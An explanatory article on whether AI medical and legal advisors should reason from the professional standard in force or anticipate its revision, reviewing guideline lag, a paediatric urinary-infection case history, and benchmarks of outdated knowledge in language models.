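# Should AI advisors follow today's professional standards or anticipate how they will change?

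## What a professional standard is, and which date an advisor should reason from

A professional standard is what a profession expects of a competent member. Some standards are written down, in codes of conduct or in clinical guidelines, which are a medical body's recommendations for managing a condition. Others exist only as common practice. Both kinds change as doctors drop treatments, new tests become expected, and professional bodies rewrite their ethical rules.

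People now ask language models (the programs behind AI chatbots) questions they used to ask a doctor or lawyer. A model learned about professional standards from text written in the past, and the advice it gives now has consequences later, sometimes years later. Its builders therefore have to decide which version of a standard it should reason from, and whether that could ever be a version that does not exist yet. Most of the evidence on this question comes from medicine, because medical bodies publish dated recommendations and researchers have studied how these change.

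### How a standard comes about

In medicine the process usually starts with clinical trials. A panel of experts sets precise questions (which patients, which treatment, compared with what, measured by which outcome), searches the literature, judges how far to trust each study and negotiates the guideline's wording. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) describes this work for German cancer guidelines. For one update on oesophageal cancer, experts screened 3,147 records and kept 267 after reading the titles and abstracts.

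The finished guideline consists of separate recommendations, and panels usually grade the strength of each. Some grades are letters. In *Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children and Infants*, an article for American family doctors, Veauthier and Miller (2020) grade one recommendation B, meaning that the evidence for it is inconsistent or of limited quality. *Urinary tract infection (recurrent)* (2018), from NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, indicates strength by the choice of verb, with "consider" marking a weaker recommendation. NICE adds that clinicians must take its guideline fully into account but need not apply it. A guideline is thus distinct from the standard of care, the legal measure of whether a clinician acted with reasonable competence. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute now ties that standard to a "reasonable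 physician" and not to custom alone.

Each of these steps takes time, so the text lags behind the evidence. Borchert and colleagues traced 22 treatments that German cancer panels newly recommended between 2022 and 2024. On average, the recommendation came 1.7 years after publication of a large late-stage trial, three years after publication of an early-stage trial, and about nine years after the first trial in humans. One panel took up a result almost 12 years after publication, while a few made their recommendation before the trial's results were out. This is a small sample from one country's cancer guidelines, and other estimates differ a great deal. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, list several, including a median of eight years from publication to guideline, with a range of 0 to 49. They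 point out that nobody knows whether the famous figure of 17 years still holds.

A guideline is also partly out of date on the day it appears. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* reports a median of 25 months between a panel's literature search and publication. The text may then go unrevised for a long time. *Optimizing management of urinary tract infections in children* (Barton, Viel-Thériault and Purewal, 2026) updated a Canadian Paediatric Society statement from 2014.

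Practice, in turn, lags the written standard. The same society announced in 2015 that it no longer recommended routine preventive antibiotics for children with urinary infections. Nine years later a Canadian review, *Impact of antibiotic prophylaxis on urinary tract infection recurrence in children*, still called continuous antibiotics "standard practice", though controversial. Such gaps can persist even when clinicians know the evidence. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how trials affected surgery in England, found that surgeons and professional bodies did take in new trials and often had plausible reasons for not acting on the strength of just one. Practice can also change before the written standard does. *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are 'Conditional'* puts the time from planning a decisive trial to revising the guideline at about ten years, long enough for practice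 to change so much that the new recommendation no longer fits.

Even a human professional can therefore find it hard to identify the standard in force, meaning the version that applies on the day of the advice. The written text may differ from practice, and the standard may vary between countries.

### Three dates and two policies

An AI advisor has three dates to keep apart:

- **The knowledge cutoff**, after which the model's training text contains little or nothing.
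- **The advice date**, when somebody asks and the model answers.
- **The outcome date**, when the consequences fall or when a patient, a colleague or a court judges the advice.

Stale advice follows a version of a standard that the profession has already replaced. It typically arises when a model treats its knowledge cutoff as today's date. Nobody defends this mistake as a policy, and the usual remedy is retrieval, which gives the model documents found by search so that it doesn't have to rely on memory.

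The dispute is about the gap between the advice date and the outcome date. Suppose the advisor knows the standard in force and has grounds to expect a different one soon. It can follow the current standard anyway, or it can anticipate, letting a forecast of the future standard change the advice it gives now. Anticipating carries its own risk of premature advice, which follows an expected standard that no body has adopted and perhaps none ever will.

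The main argument for following the current standard is that anyone can compare the advice with a published recommendation, whereas a forecast inside a model is hard for a patient or a second doctor to inspect. The panel behind the recommendation has also weighed harms, costs and conflicting studies that a reader impressed by one new trial may overlook. And because many people consult the same model, a wrong forecast would mislead all of them in the same direction. Careful clinicians have kept to current practice while openly doubting it. *The current evidence based medical management of vesicoureteral reflux*, a 2007 protocol from the SickKids hospital in Toronto, questions whether preventive antibiotics help children whose urine flows back from the bladder towards the kidneys. It still follows the hospital's past practice of prescribing them to all such children under three, pending the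 results of trials then under way.

Those who favour anticipating argue that the patient will live with the result after the advice date. If the panel finished its literature search two years ago and the advisor has since read trials that will probably change the panel's mind, an advisor who repeats the old recommendation is giving advice it has reason to think is worse. The delay comes largely from screening, drafting and meetings, which provide no evidence about the treatment. The German panels also acted early when they made recommendations before results were published.

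As a middle course, an advisor can recommend what the current standard advises and report how that standard is likely to change. It might tell a patient that the guideline advises a treatment, that two large trials since then found little benefit, and that a revision looks likely. The recommendation can still be checked against the guideline, and the patient learns what the advisor knows. But hearing about a likely change may sway the patient as much as a changed recommendation would, so the advisor still needs a reliable forecast.

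### A worked example: antibiotics to prevent children's urinary infections

Urinary infections in children often recur, and severe ones can scar the kidneys. To prevent the next infection, doctors have long given many children a low daily dose of antibiotics for months, especially children with vesicoureteral reflux, the backflow of urine that concerned the SickKids clinicians. Cochrane's *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* examines whether this works. It is a systematic review, which gathers and pools the trials on one question, and Cochrane, an international research organisation, has issued it in four versions. The 2001 and 2006 versions ended by calling for better trials, while the 2011 version and the current one, from 2019, found a small benefit.

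| Version | Children in trials against placebo or no treatment | Risk of repeat infection on antibiotics, relative to the comparison group | Reviewers' conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 151 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.77) | Large, properly randomised trials needed |
| 2006 | 406 | 0.44 (0.19 to 1.00), counting positive urine cultures | Large, properly randomised trials needed |
| 2011 | 1,069 | All trials: 0.75 (0.36 to 1.53). Trials at low risk of bias: 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) | Antibiotics appear to reduce infections; the benefit is small |
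| 2019 | 1,088 | All trials: 0.75 (0.28 to 1.98). Trials that concealed who would get which treatment: 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) | Antibiotics may reduce infections; the benefit may be small |

A relative risk of 0.68 means about a third fewer infections. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. The early estimates suggest a much larger benefit than the later ones, but the reviewers distrusted them because most of the trials had flaws known to exaggerate a treatment's effect. In October 2009, Craig, Simpson and colleagues published better evidence, from 576 Australian children, in *Antibiotic prophylaxis and recurrent urinary tract infection in children*. Over 12 months, 13% of the children on antibiotics had an infection, compared with 19% of those on placebo.

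*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses this review to illustrate a dataset of medical conclusions that changed. It dates the verdict of too little evidence to 2011 and the finding of a small benefit to 2019, but the verdict changed between 2006 and 2011. From 2011 to 2019, the main estimate stayed the same and the reviewers only worded their conclusion more cautiously. This small error shows how easily a superseded conclusion can be given too late a date.

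A Cochrane review is also only evidence. The recommendations come from other bodies, and they did not simply track it.

In January 2011, a parent might have asked whether a child with repeated urinary tract infections should take daily antibiotics. Cochrane's latest review still called for better trials, and an advisor that followed it would have said the evidence was insufficient. An advisor that tried to anticipate the next standard could have cited the Australian trial and told the parent that antibiotics prevent an infection in about six of every hundred children over a year. In March, Cochrane's reviewers reached much the same conclusion. But in August the American Academy of Pediatrics issued its own guideline, *Urinary tract infection* (2011). *Prophylactic antibiotics for children with recurrent urinary tract infections* (Robinson, Finlay and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Academy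 pooled six studies of children under two and found no significant benefit, either in children without reflux or in those with reflux of grades I to IV (the scale runs to V). An advisor that had used Cochrane's March conclusion to predict the American guideline would have given premature advice. By the autumn, the sound answer was that two respected bodies interpreted the trials differently and that any benefit was small. A model with a 2010 knowledge cutoff would have had neither the March review nor the August guideline in its training data.

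In 2018 the answer depended on the country. Robinson and colleagues had set out the Canadian position in 2015, advising against routine antibiotics, with possible exceptions for the two most severe grades of reflux or a significant abnormality of the urinary tract. The evidence that antibiotics prevent infections had just become stronger. An American trial of 607 children with reflux, published in 2014, found infections in 12.9% of those on antibiotics and 23.6% of the rest. The Canadian panel still moved away from the treatment. It estimated that doctors had to treat nine such children for two years to prevent infection in one, and it concluded that the drugs had no measurable benefit for the kidneys and that resistant bacteria were spreading. Anyone predicting the recommendation from the infection figures alone would have expected it to move toward antibiotics.

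NICE published its guideline for England on 31 October 2018. For children under 16, it allows a trial of daily antibiotics with specialist advice if other measures have failed or do not suit the child. The committee read the 2011 Cochrane review as showing no significant effect, which matches the pooled result for all trials but not the one for the better trials. Cochrane was already preparing an update, which it published in 2019 with the same estimates, so an advisor in England in November 2018 would have given the same advice whether it followed the current standard or anticipated the next one.

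By **2020** the advice had settled. Veauthier and Miller called the benefit of preventive antibiotics "small at best" and told family doctors to use them selectively, the recommendation they graded B. An advisor should have said that most children do not need preventive antibiotics and that a child at high risk of repeat infection should see a specialist. An advisor taking the middle course could have added that worry about resistance was narrowing their use. That answer still fits the guidance. *Antibiotic Stewardship in Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, a review from June 2026, says current guidelines support selective use in high-risk groups. NICE last updated its guideline in December 2024, but its recommendation for children is still based on the 2011 Cochrane review.

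### Changes of fact, of technology and of values

The Australian trial changed a factual belief about whether a drug works. The most extreme change of this kind is medical reversal, a finding that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than what it replaced. Preventive antibiotics come close to a reversal on kidney scarring, since the large trials found no protection against it, though the drugs do prevent some infections. Later trials can show whether an advisor's forecast of a factual change was right.

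Technology changes professional standards by making new things possible. Doctors deciding whether to test a feverish infant's urine can now use UTICalc, an online tool from the University of Pittsburgh that estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection and recommends testing if it is 2% or more. A patient cannot act on advice that anticipates such a change if the local clinic does not have the tool or the test.

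Changes in values are the hardest case. In May 2021 the board of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its 2011 guideline with immediate effect because it counted a child's race among the risk factors for infection. The board judged this an improper use of race that could leave infections in Black and other non-White children undiagnosed. No new trial of antibiotics prompted the decision. The rule that doctors must tell patients the truth about their illness, which earlier generations of doctors did not generally accept, also reflects a change in values. Experiments cannot settle such questions, and predicting that a profession will change its view does not show that the new view will be right. Yet a model that repeats today's values to everyone who consults it might contribute to value lock-in, where the values of one period become fixed and nobody can correct them.

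Many revisions mix these kinds. The Canadian panel relied on trial results, but it also had to decide how much weight to give one child's avoided infection against the resistance that other children will face, which the trials could not determine.

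## Finding the standard in force: what models remember

When somebody asks an AI advisor about a treatment, the model may answer from memory. That memory may be an incomplete record of the guidelines in force at the model's knowledge cutoff. The answers of a model with a June 2026 cutoff could omit a guideline that was already in force that month, so its builders have to worry about such gaps as well as later changes.

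A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text, and it tends to retain best what appears most often. When a medical body replaces a guideline, training doesn't remove the old version from that text. Textbooks, patient leaflets and health websites have also had years to repeat the old version, while the new one may have been out for only a few months. For example, many pages that cite the American Academy of Pediatrics' withdrawn guideline on urinary infections are presumably still online, with no note about the withdrawal.

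### Old reviews in the training text

Vladika and colleagues checked whether training text leans towards older work. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the makers of the open model OLMo 2 used a public collection called Dolma, which holds about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers searched Dolma for the title of every Cochrane review in their study and found that the typical number of mentions fell almost steadily with each later year of publication. The name of Cochrane's journal appears 144,493 times, and the reviews appear on many ordinary websites as well as in the academic part.

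This is only a count of titles, and a page may mention a 2004 review in order to correct it. Somebody has to question the models to find out which conclusion they learned.

### Do models repeat old verdicts?

Vladika and colleagues did so in September 2025, with two sets of questions. MedRevQA has 16,501 questions drawn from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. A language model turned each review's stated aim into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts (supported, refuted, or not enough information). A physician and one of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct. MedChangeQA is a subset of 512 questions on which a later version of the same review reached a different verdict. The same two people checked all 512 by hand.

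Eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 answered from memory. They gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of the changed questions, and the researchers concluded that all eight had memorised outdated medical information.

But with three possible verdicts, someone guessing at random would pick the outdated one a third of the time on average. Over 512 questions, they would usually pick it between 29% and 37.4% of the time. Five of the eight models fall in that range. Only Mistral 24B (38.7%), GPT-4o (39.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) exceed it.

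Even those three scores may not come from memory. Of the 512 outdated verdicts, 237 are "not enough information", because reviewers most often moved from uncertainty to a firmer view. A model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict in 46% of cases without remembering any reviews, while one that always answered "supported" would match it in 30%. The percentage therefore depends partly on how cautious a model is, so it can't show how much the model remembers.

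The researchers also scored each model against both sets of verdicts using F1, a measure that balances wrong answers against missed ones. Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts, though by less than five points, while Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest ones. Scores against the latest verdicts ranged from 26.0 to 35.3, and random guessing would score about 33. OLMo 2, the model trained on Dolma, gave the fewest outdated answers, even though the older reviews appear more often in Dolma.

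Other findings in the paper support its claim better. When the researchers read the models' explanations, they found that reliance on outdated studies was the most common reason for a wrong verdict. And on the full set of questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. A cutoff in 2023 can't explain a fall that begins in 2017, whereas thinner coverage of recent reviews could. (So could harder questions, if later reviews tended to address narrower topics.)

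The experiment's firmest finding is that these models had learned little about the questions on which reviewers had changed their minds. It is much less clear that the models had learned the old verdict instead.

### Choosing between two versions of a guideline

A newer test, TempoMed-Bench, deals with the guessing problem by including wrong answers that come from neither version of a guideline. To build it, Guan, Jin and colleagues (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026) used language models to pick out genuine guidelines from 23,195 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, and link each to earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. This gave them 3,411 guideline histories. Where they had the full text of two versions, one model extracted recommendations that had changed for the same patients and the same decision,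 and another checked that the pair matched.

Each of the 721 resulting pairs became an exam-style question with five options: the newer recommendation, the older one, two decoys, and "I do not know". One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she is not obese, because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, which also takes waist size and related illness into account, she has clinical obesity. The question names the society and the year 2024. The researchers repeated every question with the options rearranged or relabelled, because some models tend to pick options in particular positions.

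| Model | Current option (%) | Outdated option (%) | Two decoys together (%) | "I do not know" (%) | Invalid answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 2.50 | 8.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 36.67 | 9.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 5.59 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.64 | 23.81 | 16.09 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

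GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average decoy. Random guessing wouldn't produce that, so GPT-5 seems biased toward the older version here. The bias may be smaller than the ratio suggests, because some decoys are easy to dismiss. In one question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, one decoy keeps the checklists on paper and avoids automation, and the other removes human checking. The outdated option was once a serious recommendation and would attract even a reader who had never seen either guideline.

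GPT-4o looks far weaker than GPT-5 in this table mostly because it often answered "I do not know". When it chose one of the four recommendations, it picked the current one 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 did. Admitting ignorance is useful in an advisor that can search, because it gives the advisor a reason to look the answer up.

The researchers then asked the same questions about the past, for instance by replacing 2024 with 2022, which makes the older option correct. The models' accuracy dropped to between a quarter and just over half of their accuracy on the newer guidelines. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may cause models to lose historical knowledge. Another possibility is that the models largely ignore the year and choose whatever looks like the best modern care. That would produce high scores on current guidelines and low ones on past guidelines, even in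 a model that had learned both.

In a further experiment, the researchers took guidelines with two versions and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the model agreed with the new statement and with the old one. GPT-5 switched from old to new at the right time in 3.64% of cases. In 12.73% it endorsed the new statement for every year, and in 78.18% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. The percentages fit a sample of 55, so 3.64% would be two cases. The marking scheme is also questionable for the earliest years, because it expects agreement with the old statement from 2000 onwards, although the earliest old guideline in the collection dates from 2001. Even so, answers that change back and forth between neighbouring years are a bad sign in an advisor that has to identify which version holds on a given day.

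A patient's question is harder than these in one respect because patients rarely name the guideline and its year. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) includes a more realistic condition, in which the model receives only the clinical topic and must give the current recommendation from memory.

### Does memory stop at the cutoff?

When Guan and colleagues grouped the results by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy declined roughly in a straight line, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because recent guidelines appear less often in the training text, which fits the pattern in Dolma.

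The missing drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models wrote the questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. When the researchers instead blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in, all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. In a second collection of abstracts, the fall was 3.5 to 5.3 points. A model may be able to answer a rewritten question by reasoning, without having seen the paper. The same could be true of a clinical case in which one option is recognisably better care.

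A more ordinary reason a model might know a recommendation issued after its cutoff is that the content had already appeared elsewhere. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 20 cases in which a model followed a guideline published after the model's release. Some recommendations had been carried over from the previous version, and others had precursors in earlier literature, such as a 2019 consensus paper on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery. TempoMed-Bench excludes recommendations that stayed the same, but precursors could still help a model answer correctly. Guidelines usually lag behind the trials they rely on, so a model trained in the meantime could have learned the results.

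This complicates the choice between following the current standard and anticipating changes to it. A model trained on the trials and commentaries but not the guideline may give the expected recommendation as if it were already in force. The advice would be premature even though nobody told the model to anticipate changes and it made no deliberate forecast.

One medical study did find that the training cutoff had a sharp effect on accuracy. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* uses 363 multiple-choice questions based on differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, trained on later text, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs fall before the newer version, scored significantly lower. The study attributes the difference to how recent the training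 data was, "not mere parameter count".

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two models with early cutoffs are also the weaker ones and might have lagged on any set of medical questions. A fairer test would add recommendations that stayed the same between 2021 and 2023. If the older models matched the newer ones on those and fell behind only on the changed ones, the cutoff would be the likely cause. COVID-19 is also an unusual subject, because journalists, hospitals and governments wrote about each change in treatment at once. A new recommendation probably entered the training text in far more copies than, say, a revised guideline on thyroid nodules would.

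Law allows a cleaner test because an amendment to a statute takes effect on a set date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes with 312 questions, which legal experts selected from 697 written by a language model. Of these, 115 depend on amendments that came into force after November 1, 2024, too late for the training data of the two models tested on them. In one, a tenant objects by email to the end of a lease in February 2025. Before January 1, 2025, the law required a signed letter, but now an email is enough.

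Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law in 13.91% of cases. It reached the right outcome in 40%, but many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. None of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. The prompt told it to reply with a set phrase if it lacked the information, but it never used the phrase, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

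These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions on which the old wording leads to a different result. They still show that models can give outdated advice when a rule changes on a single day and earlier texts offer few hints of the new one. Medical recommendations usually change less abruptly, which may be why TempoMed-Bench found a slope. In either field, the person asking can't tell from the model's fluent answer that it is out of date.

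### What search adds

Simple retrieval helps less than one might expect. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the top result from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, to each of their 512 changed questions. F1 scores rose by 3.2 to 16.2 points across five models, but the best model reached only 42.2.

Guan and colleagues tested fuller systems that let the model use several search tools. ToolUniverse is a library of such tools, and Biomni is a ready-made research agent for biomedicine.

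| Model | Search system | Right on the current guideline (%) | Right on the past guideline (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.56 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.73 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.87 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55 | 43.62 |

The paper summarises the effect of search as a change of -3.15 to +14.14 percentage points, but the largest gain was for past guidelines. For the current guideline, which is the one a patient needs, the changes ranged from -3.15 to +5.6 points.

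The scores without search are also higher here than in the main results, where GPT-5 scored 70.69% and GPT-4.1 scored 71.11%. Excluding invalid and "I do not know" answers raises those figures to 79.8% and 78.1%, so the search comparison probably counts only questions the models answered. The gains and losses are still informative, but comparing 85.3% with 70.69% would overstate the effect of search.

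Guan and colleagues trace one failure in detail. An agent had to answer a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract, according to a 2022 Spanish guideline. Its search of a guideline database returned nothing. A web search then found the right guideline, along with a 2016 guideline on diagnosing the tumour, a separate 2023 guideline from one of the same societies, and European guidance. The agent fetched the correct record but still answered wrongly. The researchers blame the conflicting documents. Missing text may also have contributed, since the record contained only an abstract with no follow-up schedule.

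The German law study separates these problems better. With ordinary web search, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of an amended statute in 16.52% of cases, barely more than from memory. Search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate from 5.22% to 55.65%. Searching was optional for both models, so ChatGPT-5.1 may have improved less because it often didn't search. Prior and colleagues then built a system in which software reads the date of the events from the question, discards every version of the law that was not valid on that date, and then looks for relevant paragraphs. With this system, both models applied the right version in over 70% of cases. Accuracy was about the same with two different methods of finding the paragraphs, but fell substantially without the date filter.

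The filter also reduces the opposite mistake of applying amended wording to events that took place before the amendment. On another 113 questions that test for this, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the right version 15.04% of the time from memory, 62.83% with web search and up to 73.45% with the filter. Web search did noticeably better on recent events than on older ones, which the researchers link to search engines ranking newer pages higher.

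A model can give the wrong answer even when it has the right document. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave GPT-5 the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases, and it correctly named the overruled cases 71.19% of the time.

A medical advisor could use the same kind of filter, but somebody would have to build the record it relies on. German statutes come with dates of validity, but a clinical guideline may stay online for years after its publisher has replaced it, and several bodies may have guidelines in force on the same condition. The record would need the issuing body, the country, and the dates of publication and withdrawal for each recommendation. Without it, the model has to work out which of several search results applies, which the agent with the Spanish guideline failed to do.

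### What developers tell their models

Because a model has no clock, developers state the date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the wording for the company's Claude apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and includes the current date, which the software fills in. According to the prompt, when later developments could have made the model's knowledge out of date, "Claude states this and explicitly directs the person to web search".

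The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 is shorter. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes the September version, which gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, "past which it can't answer reliably". Claude is to imagine itself as "a highly informed individual" from that month talking to someone on today's date. The comparison makes clear that time has passed and that the world may have changed in ways the model doesn't know about.

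Google's approach focuses more on search. A template for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit reproduces, includes instructions to follow the current date when writing search queries and the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year." It then gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. The reminder matters because a model that assumes the wrong year may search for and retrieve last year's guideline instead of the current one.

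Developers can also add single facts to a system prompt. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison also quotes, includes a notice about events involving export controls, a statement that Claude knows of the events only from that notice, and an instruction to check for newer information when it can search. A medical service could use such notices for urgent withdrawals of guidance, though hardly for every revision.

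Anthropic notes that its published prompts do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies build Claude into their own products. A hospital that builds an advisor this way has to supply the date and the search rules itself. The training cutoff also depends on which model the hospital picks. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which does not yet list Fable 5.1, gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The published text is also incomplete. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it listed web search guidelines among further blocks that Anthropic doesn't publish. This is only the model's own account, but without those guidelines, outsiders can't tell exactly when the app instructs Claude to search.

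A more serious weakness is that the published wording makes doubt depend on the cutoff. The "highly informed individual" of June 2026 would know the 2024 and 2025 guidelines at least as well as those of 2010, but evidence from Dolma and TempoMed-Bench suggests that a model may not. GPT-5 and the other models in these tests are older than Fable 5.1. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but a later cutoff alone wouldn't close them.

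For professional standards, a better rule would have the model decide whether to search based on the subject of the question, whatever the date of the last revision it remembers. Suppose a parent asks Fable 5.1 whether an infant with a fever needs a urine test. The Academy withdrew its guideline in 2021, five years before the model's cutoff, so an instruction to worry about developments after June 2026 would not prompt the model to check whether the guideline it remembers is still in force.

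## Applying a revised standard once the model has it

A model can still give wrong advice after it finds the text of the guideline in force. A revision usually changes only parts of a recommendation, so the model has to apply each change and keep the rest as it was.

Researchers who test how well models apply a revised standard assess three things. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the direction of the change, for example that more people now qualify for a treatment. It is clinically correct if it agrees with the new guidance. It fully incorporates the revision if it gives every clinically important part, including who qualifies, the dose, the threshold and the strength of the recommendation.

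### An answer that mixes two versions

In 2013 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that grades preventive care, recommended yearly lung cancer scans for certain smokers and former smokers. USPSTF (2021) replaced this recommendation with one that covers more people. Both versions measure smoking in pack-years, and one pack-year is a pack a day for a year. AAFP's *USPSTF Recommends Lung Cancer Screening with Low-dose CT*, a notice for American family doctors, lists the 2013 grade as B, the same as in 2021.

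A model that receives both texts might answer that the guidance changed in 2021, so adults aged 50 to 80 should now have a yearly low-dose CT scan if they have at least 30 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

| Part of the recommendation | 2013 | 2021 | The imagined answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Yearly low-dose CT | Yearly low-dose CT | Correct |
| Starting age | 55 | 50 | Correct |
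| Upper age | 80 | 80 | Correct |
| Smoking history | 30 pack-years | 20 pack-years | Outdated |
| Time since quitting | Up to 15 years | Up to 15 years | Correct |
| Strength | B | B | "Should", with no grade |

The answer mentions the revision and gives its date, but one outdated number makes it wrong for many of the people the revision was meant to reach. A 52-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 24 years qualifies for a scan under the 2021 text but not under this answer. If she had smoked for 32 years, the answer would correctly recommend a scan, which she would not have qualified for under the 2013 text. Testing the model only on very heavy smokers would therefore not reveal the error.

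The answer also omits the 2021 instruction to stop screening when a health problem substantially limits a person's life expectancy, or their ability or willingness to have lung surgery. The omission doesn't matter for a healthy 52-year-old, but it could lead a dying patient to have a pointless scan.

A model could also confuse the recommended age limit for screening with Medicare's limit on coverage. Medicare covers these scans only up to age 77, according to the American Lung Association's *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit* (updated February 2026). An advisor should tell a 78-year-old about both limits and explain that Medicare's is a payment rule, not a medical recommendation.

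### How much the new text helps

TempoMed-Bench's search results combine failures to find the right guideline with failures to use it. Giving the model the guideline directly isolates the failures to use it and shows how much having the guideline helps.

Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 on a newly revised standard. On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guidance on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Within a week, the researchers asked GPT-4 about five invented patients for whom the two versions gave different advice. They then repeated each question with the complete new guideline attached. Seven physicians rated the answers. The share of ratings that found them consistent with the 2024 guideline rose from 51% without the attachment to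 91% with it, which would be 18 and 32 of 35 ratings.

One of the five patients is a 14-year-old girl with significant liver scarring but not cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of scarring. The 2015 rule excluded her because it covered only adults with cirrhosis. The 2024 rule includes adolescents and accepts significant scarring. A model that applied only one of these changes would still leave her untreated.

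Five patients are too few to show how often such errors happen, and the physicians agreed only moderately on which answers were consistent with the guideline.

### ChronoEvo: recognising a revision and incorporating it

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* measures these errors on a much larger scale, with a benchmark called ChronoEvo. The researchers took from the guideline histories in TempoMed-Bench only the cases in which one guideline directly revised another. They had the full text of both versions for 379 of these revisions. GPT-5 extracted 1,849 changed recommendations from those texts, then checked each one against both versions in a separate pass, which left 1,709.

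The researchers sorted the changes into 12 kinds. New recommendations are the most common, with 541 cases. Other kinds are changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), dose or schedule (152), strength or certainty (149), thresholds (116) and monitoring (76). The rest are expansions (104) and restrictions (65) of the eligible population, removals (75), replacements (73), and 17 changes that fit nowhere else.

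The paper also sets up three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the model receives the earlier recommendation, passages from the updated guideline, the year of each, and an instruction to update the recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it receives the earlier recommendation and its year but nothing from the update. In the closed-book condition, it receives only the topic. The main results all come from the full-evidence condition, which should be the easiest.

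To see whether the new passages had any effect, the researchers first measured the word overlap between the model's answer and the new recommendation, then subtracted the overlap between the old and new recommendations. A positive result means the answer is closer to the new wording than the old recommendation is. For Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied in most detail, the result was positive for 90.2% of revisions. But an answer can share most of its words with the new recommendation and still give the wrong dose, so GPT-5 also graded every answer for meaning. The table shows nine of the 14 models.

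| Model | Recognised the revision (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully incorporated it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
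| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

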